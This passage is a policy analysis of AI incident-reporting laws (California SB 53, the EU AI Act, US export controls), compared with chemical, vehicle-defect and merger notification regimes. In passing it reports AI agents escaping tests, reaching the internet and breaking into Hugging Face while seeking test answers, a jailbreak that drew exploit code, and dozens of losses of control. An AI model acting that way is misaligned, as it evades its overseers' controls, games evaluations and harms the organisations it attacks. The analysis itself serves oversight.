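Cloud companies' records could confirm the approximate dates and scale of a training run, because they show who rented the chips, how many, for how long and whether they were connected as a single cluster. The American proposal of 2024 would have collected reports from the owners of very large clusters as well as from developers, so officials could have compared the two. But a cloud company does not normally see what its customers train, and a developer can rent from several suppliers at once. Some developers have no outside supplier for officials to ask. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed itself.

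Even perfect records of computation would leave out most of what an incident report contains. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test uses the same chips, and about the same electricity, as one that stays inside it.

### Employees who come forward

Some OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet in May, weeks before anyone outside the company knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned before he signed SB 53, had recommended protecting whistleblowers as part of a "trust but verify" approach.

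SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public as a result of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share disclosures with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

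The second ground is valuable because it does not require a breach of the law. An OpenAI employee who thought the July attack revealed a catastrophic danger could have gone to the attorney general, even though Cal OES's view was that the company did not have to report to the state.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computer cluster may be the first to notice something strange but might not qualify. Outside contractors do not qualify, although a contractor's mistake let Anthropic's models reach the internet. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but mainly when they report a violation of the law. Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, is not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures.

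None of the facts in the table came publicly from a whistleblower. Employees may have reported confidentially to the attorney general, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

### Promises checked from public documents

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so it favours compulsory outside audits. The events of 2026 largely match its description.

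SB 53 does give outsiders one way to check a large developer, which is to compare its binding safety framework with what it publishes about each new model. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has done this twice with OpenAI.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and that the company had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's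 wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on substitutes.

The second complaint, in September, concerned risk tiers that OpenAI had committed to assigning. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published for regulators in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it describes the newer document as an explanation of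 how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's answer in February was reasonable, if its reading of its own ambiguous rule was honest. Its answer in September was weaker because it did not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and no one could tell from the published documents whether it had. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they do under their frameworks, so a private assessment of loss of control would raise a different legal problem.

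These checks take few resources and don't need the company's cooperation. But they work only where a company has made a specific promise, and a company caught breaking one can make its next framework vaguer. They also need an official to act on them. When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

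## Confidentiality, backlogs and the capacity to use reports

A company can report on time and tell the whole truth, and the government may still learn nothing from it. Three things have to happen after a report arrives:

- Somebody reads it.
- Somebody who knows the subject judges how serious it is.
- The information reaches people who can act on it, who may work in another office or for another government.

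### More than 3,000 unreviewed warnings

Chemical companies must send substantial-risk notices to EPA immediately, but EPA has been much slower to review them. In October 2025, EPA announced that it had worked through a backlog of more than 3,000 notices that had been growing for four years (EPA, 2025). Staff flagged 920 of them, or about 31%, as "high interest" and sent them to other parts of the agency.

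If the notices piled up evenly over the four years, the average one had waited about two years, and the backlog grew by about 750 notices a year, or three every working day. If it takes two hours to read a notice and decide who should see it, keeping up would have taken another 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Judging the evidence in a notice takes far longer, but EPA had fallen behind on this initial sorting.

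EPA also now sends notices to about 65 contacts across the agency, and an automated system emails staff each week about new ones that may bear on their work. This should help a notice about a pesticide, for example, reach the people who regulate pesticides. But staff can ignore a weekly email, and EPA did not report whether any of the 920 notices had led to a restriction. The announcement is also not a neutral account, because it credits the Trump administration with the improvements even though most of the four years fell under the previous administration.

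Outsiders could have read many of these notices before EPA staff did, because EPA automatically posts the non-confidential ones on a public website. A university toxicologist or a rival manufacturer might have spotted a danger while the notice was still waiting for agency review. Outsiders can't provide this safeguard for reports that only the agency may see.

### Too few reviewers, or the wrong ones

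EPA's reviews of new chemicals have also run late. GAO found in 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline in fewer than 10% of the premanufacture reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. EPA mainly blamed a staff shortage. GAO agreed that staffing was a problem but thought EPA had planned badly for it. EPA had assessed its skills and set hiring targets in March 2021, but its officials admitted that the assessment was already out of date. EPA also had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the people it needed.

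GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports interviews with 19 manufacturers. Sixteen had experienced delays, which they blamed on too few staff and reviewers without enough expertise, among other causes. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it favoured older chemicals already on the market. Nine were frustrated at not knowing where their submission stood. The manufacturers are a small group with an interest in faster reviews, and GAO did not check all of their complaints.

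GAO's other finding, which does not depend on the companies, is that EPA's management of the programme did not follow most of 13 recommended practices. For example, a draft plan from August 2024 set five goals without identifying the staff and money each would need. EPA accepted GAO's recommendations.

An agency can be short of capacity even when few reports arrive. In the 2024 fiscal year EPA received 192 new-chemical notices and 242 requests for exemptions, fewer than two submissions per working day. But a full review has 13 steps and requires chemists, engineers and specialists in human health and ecology, who often have to work without toxicity tests.

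The two backlogs differ in who notices them. Because new chemicals now need EPA's approval, every late review leaves a company waiting, and companies complain to Congress. Companies don't have to wait for EPA to read a substantial-risk notice, so they lose no money when it goes unread. Developers would likewise have little reason to object if their AI incident reports piled up.

### A car defect that was already in the files

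American carmakers also have a notification duty. A law passed in 2000, after tyre failures on Ford vehicles had killed many people, requires them to regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. The agency is supposed to use these figures to find defects before more people die.

In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how well NHTSA used carmakers' reports, in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*. NHTSA ran statistical tests on the carmakers' figures, but the staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics. The agency also did little to check whether carmakers had put their reports in the right categories.

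Drivers sent NHTSA about 78,000 complaints in 2014, or more than 300 every working day. One employee made the first pass through all of them, often spending only seconds on each, and set aside about 90%.

The inspector general paid particular attention to an ignition switch in General Motors cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. NHTSA had a state trooper's report on a fatal 2006 crash that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not inflated. Staff reviewed the report but missed the connection. General Motors did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

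General Motors deserves much of the blame, since it later admitted concealing the defect from the agency. But the government had the trooper's report about seven years before the recall. A better reporting rule would not have helped, because the people who saw the report didn't understand what it meant.

### Why chemical companies keep their notices secret

Confidentiality limits how many people can make up for an agency's mistakes. In 2005 EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information the company claimed as confidential. One company might conceal only its planned production volume and another might also conceal the chemical's identity, so the figure does not show how much of the information was secret.

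Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. They send the notice before the product is on sale, when a competitor that learned its structure and production method could copy it without paying for the research. Customers' names and sales forecasts would also help a competitor. If every notice became public, some companies might delay new products or disclose as little as possible in their notices.

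The secrecy also kept information from other regulators. EPA could show confidential material to federal officials and contractors, but generally not to state agencies or foreign governments. Some state officials wanted toxicity information for emergency planning, so that rescue workers would know which plants held highly toxic substances, but they could not get it from EPA even when EPA had it.

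EPA could reject a confidentiality claim that had no good basis, but each challenge took time, and the agency told GAO that it lacked the resources to challenge many. A 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. A company lost almost nothing by marking too much information as confidential, and EPA had to prove that a claim was unjustified.

Congress changed this in 2016. Companies must now justify most claims when they make them, although some categories, such as details of the manufacturing process, are exempt. EPA must review nearly every claim that conceals the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. State, tribal and local governments can obtain confidential information when they need it to administer or enforce a law, and so can medical staff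 and rescue workers in an emergency. The law still does not list foreign governments as recipients.

These rules make information sharing more sensible, but staff must also spend time reviewing confidentiality claims. One company's secrets can also keep another from getting information it needs. One manufacturer complained to GAO that when EPA assessed a new chemical by comparing it with similar ones, it would not identify them, so the company could not tell whether the comparison was fair.

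### Who reads California's AI reports

California's SB 53 treats secrecy more simply, exempting incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures from the state's Public Records Act, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A developer doesn't have to claim or justify confidentiality, and the exemption has no end date. Officials can refuse requests for the documents, so outsiders can't also review them, as the public can with many chemical notices.

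Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer sends, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. The law does not expressly require the office to review the summaries of internal use. Cal OES must limit access to those summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

The reports go to the state's cybersecurity centre, which runs the Cal OES web portal. Another provision on Counsel Stack requires the centre to warn public bodies and private partners about cyberattacks, assess risks to critical infrastructure and share threat information with the federal government. Its staff should be well placed to judge a report of an agent stealing passwords, but it takes different knowledge to judge a developer's claim that its model could not help anyone make a dangerous biological virus, or that its monitoring would catch a deceptive model.

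Cal OES appears to be hiring some of the right people. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others while at the University of Oxford, now works there. But the portal's web page does not give the number of reviewers or reports received, and the office gave legislators no count of reports in August.

The workload under the present law is probably small. If five large developers each sent a summary every quarter, Cal OES would receive 20 a year, so it is unlikely to repeat EPA's backlog. The harder problem will be judging what a short summary omits. The workload could grow if the state widens the definition of a reportable incident, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends. Under a wider definition, OpenAI alone might have had to report most of the 80 or more losses of control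 it acknowledged to the attorney general.

Outside specialists could eventually take on some of the work. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent organisations that can review AI models for safety. But the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until May 1, 2027 just to publish the criteria for applying, so Cal OES will have to manage without these organisations for some time.

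### The first annual summary

Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, starting January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page on the legislature's website for tracking such reports, lists the first report as due that day.

The summary will be easy to misread, because it is required to cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If developers file ten reports and the office reviews six, a reader who sees only the second number would think there had been fewer incidents, when the office had fallen behind. Cal OES could solve this by also giving the number of reports it received, which SB 53 does not appear to prevent. The reporting duty also does not cover the internal-use summaries, so legislators may not learn how many of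 those arrived or whether anyone found a problem in one.

Anonymity is difficult with so few companies. If the report described a model breaking into an AI platform while looking for test answers, everyone would know the developer was OpenAI. To hide the developer's identity, Cal OES might have to describe the incident so vaguely that nobody could learn from it.

Cal OES has been slow with other reports. It is supposed to review what went wrong after major disasters, but 23 of these reviews were unfinished, some dating back to 2017, according to a California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill. LAist reported that the office's review of the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires began in January 2025. Cal OES replied that the scale, complexity and number of its reviews affect how long they take. These delays show that the office can leave a required report unfinished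 for years, but they are only modest evidence about the AI reports, because a disaster review is a much bigger job than a summary of a few AI incidents.

### Getting a report to someone who can act

Only the attorney general, not Cal OES, can sue a developer under SB 53. The law allows but does not require either office to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

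The clause leaves out several others who might need a report, including other states (New York and Illinois have frameworks modelled on SB 53), foreign regulators, and companies whose systems an escaped model is attacking. The cybersecurity centre's ordinary duty to give warnings may cover the last case.

The clause on passing reports along does not cover the internal-use summaries. If a Cal OES analyst read a summary and suspected that a developer had broken its own safety framework, the obvious next step would be to tell the attorney general, but SB 53 has no explicit rule on whether the analyst may hand over the summary. Officials could probably argue that the attorney general's staff need to know, but it would be better to settle the question before a case arises.

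### The European AI Office

The European Commission counted more than 125 staff in the AI Office in 2025. Fewer of them can assess a notice, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption, and its staff include lawyers, economists and administrators. The office must now read developers' answers to its August requests for information as well as notices and incident reports.

In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help in assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The panel is useful partly because its members can do this without being asked.

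European officials must protect trade secrets, but Article 78 of the AI Act lets them share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. This permits broader sharing than American chemical law or the list of recipients in SB 53. Broader sharing would matter for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved several companies.

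### Secret rules in Washington

The federal government has kept secret its own framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products. In November the administration was refusing to release key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release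 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter in which the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. One was the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

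Some of this secrecy may be justified, for instance if the framework describes classified tests of what a model can do. But a company's need to protect trade secrets does not justify keeping the government's own rules from the public. Californians can at least read SB 53 and work out what a developer should have reported. Without the federal text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework or whether officials treat all companies alike.

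### What a leak could do

The case for secrecy is stronger for some reports. A full account of how a model escaped might describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed and that other developers share. A criminal or a foreign government could use that flaw to break in and steal a model's weights. An office that collects such accounts from every leading developer becomes a target itself.

Hackers have broken into government systems that hold companies' confidential information. In 2016 intruders got into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and traders used companies' unpublished results to make more than $4 million. In January 2024 hackers got into a federal cybersecurity agency's system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence of theft but warned the plants that it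 was possible.

The danger depends heavily on what the report contains:

| Information | Who else could use it | Danger if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of reports received and reviewed | Legislators and the public, to judge the agency | Very low |
| The kind of incident and the harm it caused | Other regulators, researchers and customers | Low, though it may identify and embarrass the developer |
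| How a model got past its developer's controls | Other developers with similar systems | High until they fix the flaw, and usually much lower afterwards |
| Passwords, network plans and the location of model weights | Hardly anyone outside the developer | High |
| Detailed results on building weapons | A few government specialists | High, and it may stay high for years |

SB 53 gives everything in the table the same exemption when it appears in a developer's report. This exemption is safe for the last two rows but excessive for the first two. Information in the third row needs a delay more than permanent secrecy. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after it had linked its agents to the break-in, so at least one developer thought it could safely disclose a great deal that soon.

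Publicity might make developers less candid about their weaknesses, but Cal OES could publish how many reports it has received and reviewed without revealing anything developers wrote.

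## What an agency can do once it has been told

An agency that reads a report promptly and understands it may still be unable to do anything useful. It may lack the legal power to act, or it may learn of a danger too late to prevent it. Merger law illustrates the effect of timing. In 1976 Congress changed when the government found out about large mergers but kept the same test for whether a merger was illegal.

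### Mergers before 1976

*A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) describes how companies spent much of the twentieth century looking for ways around merger law. After Congress banned price-fixing agreements in 1890, rivals merged into single companies. When it banned acquisitions of competitors in 1914, they bought each other's factories and other assets. Congress closed that loophole in 1950, and some companies then began merging in secret. By the time officials heard about these "midnight mergers", the companies had already shared information and combined their assets.

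Companies are very hard to separate once they have merged. The merged company may have closed one of two plants, dismissed that plant's managers and moved its customers to the other. A court can order the company to sell what is left, but it can't make the staff forget a former rival's costs and prices.

Even a merger that the government challenged at once could take many years to undo. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas bought control of Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which might have competed with it to supply California. The Justice Department sued the same year. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1964, but the separation was not complete until 1974. The deal was public, but El Paso could keep the business during the litigation, so it had a strong incentive to let the case continue.

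Premerger filings and the waiting period shifted the burden of delay to the companies that want to merge, which now have to stay separate while officials investigate.

The agencies intervene in very few of the deals they hear about. The FTC and the Justice Department gave these figures in their annual reports to Congress:

| Fiscal year | Deals notified | Second requests | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
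| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 50 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 28 |

About 2% of notified deals led to a second request, and there was roughly one challenge for every 60 notices. Challenges outnumbered second requests in 2022, which was possible because a year's challenges can involve deals from the previous year. The agencies also count a deal as challenged if the companies dropped or changed it after hearing officials' objections, so many of the challenges never reached a judge.

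The waiting period is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs companies. Suppose 2 of every 100 notified deals would each do $50 million of harm, and officials can prevent 80% of that harm before closing but only 20% afterwards. Acting before closing would prevent an extra $60 million of harm, so the wait is worthwhile if it costs companies less than $600,000 per notified deal on average.

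Notice can still have some value after a merger is complete. American securities law requires a listed company to promptly announce a completed merger worth at least 10% of its own assets. Barrios and Wollmann compared deals just below and just above that line, excluding those large enough to require a premerger filing. Above the line, the share of deals with an announcement was 34 percentage points higher, and the share between competitors was 11 points lower. The share between competitors showed no such drop among deals that companies had already reported to the agencies.

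This suggests that companies avoid some mergers with competitors if officials will learn about them, even after closing, because the government can still sue at that point. But many companies don't disclose their mergers. Barrios and Wollmann estimate that undisclosed mergers by listed companies totaled more than $2.3 trillion between 2002 and 2016.

### Nine chemicals in almost 18 years

Chemicals already in use gave EPA a problem much like the one merger officials had before 1976. About 62,000 were on the market when EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979. GAO found that by 1994 EPA had issued rules controlling only nine chemicals in almost 18 years, five already in use and four new. EPA had also put temporary controls on a small percentage of new chemicals while it waited for more information.

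The main reason was the legal burden. EPA could restrict a chemical only if the risk was "unreasonable", a term the Toxic Substances Control Act did not define. EPA officials took this to mean they had to present substantial evidence that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs. A ban costs most when an industry uses the chemical widely, so the standard was hardest to meet for some of the chemicals that mattered most.

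EPA also needed evidence about a chemical before it could order tests. It had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it. Writing a rule to require the tests could take 24 to 30 months and cost up to $234,000 for a single chemical. EPA had reviewed about 1,200 existing chemicals and was reviewing about 100 more a year. At that rate, it would have needed about 160 years to review the more than 16,000 it considered to be of potential concern.

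Asbestos is the best-known example. EPA spent years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all products that contained it, and had considerable evidence that it seriously harmed health. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule. The court found the evidence insufficient and said EPA had not shown that the rule was the least burdensome adequate restriction, as the law then required. Another notice about the dangers of asbestos would have made no difference, because EPA already knew about them.

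The 2016 amendment dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and barred EPA from considering cost when judging whether a risk was unreasonable. In March 2024, 33 years after the court's decision, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported. It gave some users years to comply.

EPA has said that before the amendment it made a formal safety determination on only about 20% of the new chemical submissions it received, and the rest could go to market without one. Every new chemical now needs a determination before it can be sold, so an unfinished review delays the company's sales, whereas before it could leave people exposed to a chemical EPA had not finished reviewing.

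Companies complain about the late reviews, partly because they think delay keeps older chemicals in use. If a new solvent is safer than the one it would replace, a longer review means workers breathe the old one for longer. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens, or how much harm the compulsory finding has prevented. The case for making companies wait is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

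### What AI regulators can do with a notice

None of the main AI notification duties includes a waiting period, so their usefulness depends on what else the agency can do and how quickly.

The American training-run proposal of 2024 would have given its agency the least power to act on what it was told. It rested on the Bureau of Industry and Security's power to survey industry, which let the Bureau demand answers and seek penalties from a company that refused to give them, but did not let it stop a training run. If a company had truthfully reported that its next model might help people make biological weapons, the Bureau would have needed another law, or the company's cooperation, to do anything about it.

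California's attorney general can seek fines, but SB 53 does not let him or Cal OES suspend a training run or order a company to stop using a model internally. A court might order either under older laws. The attorney general's nuisance case against OpenAI asks for an order to remove the danger from its testing, but he brought it four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, compulsory measures to reduce risk, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.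 A real fine would depend on the previous year's turnover, but it would still be far larger than California's.

The AI Office says it prefers to begin with informal discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its formal powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents and becomes more severe. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Before August the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

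The Commission sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

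OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the companies' summer incidents, including whether the models had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.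 People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act's research exemption defeats that argument, the Commission could not fine the companies on that basis.

The European powers also apply mostly to what a company offers to others. Restricting sales or ordering a recall does little about a model the developer has never put on the market.

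### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

The US executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is harder to classify as notification or approval. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a very capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The relevant section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

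Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

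The information behind the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, not from a notification duty. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the technique led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code that exploited one. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's report had prompted the order.

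The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

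Anthropic later tested other models and found that several, including some weaker ones, could identify the same vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument, but much of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published the order or its reasons. Officials may also have been more worried about future jailbreaks than about this one.

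Anthropic says the US government was among those that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The government did not stop the release but then acted within days on a report from another company. A duty like California's would not have produced that report either, since a jailbreak that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident.

Commerce eased the order in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) still found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. On June 30 the department lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained new filters to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and a federal testing centre had checked them. In a letter cited by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for and address security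 risks proactively.

### Whether this was approval

The June 2 executive order and the June 12 letter do not strictly contradict each other, because the order's disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary framework, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Still, a developer who read the order on June 2 would have had little reason to expect what happened to Anthropic.

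The Commerce Department probably relied on export control law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had proposed the training-run reports, can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a hearing or public comment. Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law might not cover it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export law a "strained fit". Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on these questions.

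While the order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully restore access for foreign users without Commerce's approval. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

OpenAI's case is less clear. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wider launch. No public order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The centre often criticizes the administration, but it is hard to disagree on this point, because a notice works much like an application if the agency can ban the product the same afternoon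 without explaining why.

Merger officials work to a published timetable and need a judge to block a deal. The federal AI framework, by contrast, was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. It was also unclear whether a participating company could still share its model with other governments, which would matter to the European AI Office.

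Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear procedures. Its experience may make other developers more careful about what they voluntarily tell the government. But none of Anthropic's known disclosures to the government caused the order, and staying silent would not have protected it from Amazon's report.

### What an agency cannot undo

Commerce could have Fable and Mythos withdrawn in an evening because they ran on computers where Anthropic could cut off customers' access. But the order did not remove the ability it targeted, because other models found the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which Commerce's letter to Anthropic does not affect.

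If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the model can no longer be withdrawn. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, even if the developer deletes its own copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the danger after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Unlike most incidents a company could report, a theft of weights cannot be undone. Prompt notice still lets officials warn potential targets and perhaps find the thief. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft only if somebody has died or been injured.

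A model in internal use is easier to stop, at least physically, because the company controls every copy. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The legal power to order this is less certain:

| Regime | Can officials stop training? | Can they stop internal use? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US training-run proposal (2024) | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, though a court might under another law | No, though a court might under another law | No, though a court might under another law |
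| EU AI Act | No express power | Perhaps, by requiring measures to reduce risk, if the Act applies | Yes, within the EU |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Untested | Partly: the order barred foreign employees | In practice, yes |

The June order restricted a developer's internal use of its models more than a recall would. Oddly, Anthropic's American staff could have kept using the models while their foreign colleagues could not. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

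Stopping a model also does not undo the work it has already done. In the three months between two of California's summaries, a new model might write much of the software for training its successor and generate part of the training data. If officials then persuaded the company to switch off the first model, the successor would still exist, perhaps with some of the same faults. They could ask the company to discard the successor as well, but they would first have to know how it was made. Neither California's summaries nor the European notice has to record which earlier models helped build a new one.

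The last good moment to intervene depends on what the company plans to do. Officials can still limit the harm from a hosted product after its release, but they have to act before a company publishes downloadable weights. If they are worried about a model helping to build its successor, they have to act before the company uses it for that work.

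## The case for notification and the proposals to change it

An agency may learn too little from a notice, learn it too late, or lack the power to act on it. Many experts still favour notification duties for AI, and their argument rests on five premises:

1. Developers know things about their models that governments need to know.
2. A legal duty will bring this information out.
3. The information will be accurate and will arrive in time to be useful.
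4. The agency can interpret it.
5. Officials will make better decisions because they have it.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, notification would work in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Who makes the case

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the most complete case for notification in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to alert officials and developers to new dangers, put pressure on careless developers, and help lawmakers write rules that fit the technology. They cite early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models, as an example of what happens without reporting.

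Their list of things to report is much longer than SB 53's. It includes current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and "near misses" that could have caused harm but did not. The items in an appendix on cybersecurity include a description of any incident in which somebody used a model to enter a network without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face two years later nearly fits that item, except that the item refers to a human attacker.

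The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy drew on the history of tobacco companies, which had internal evidence that smoking was harmful and kept it from the public for decades. The report argued that governments therefore need a way to obtain and check what AI companies know.

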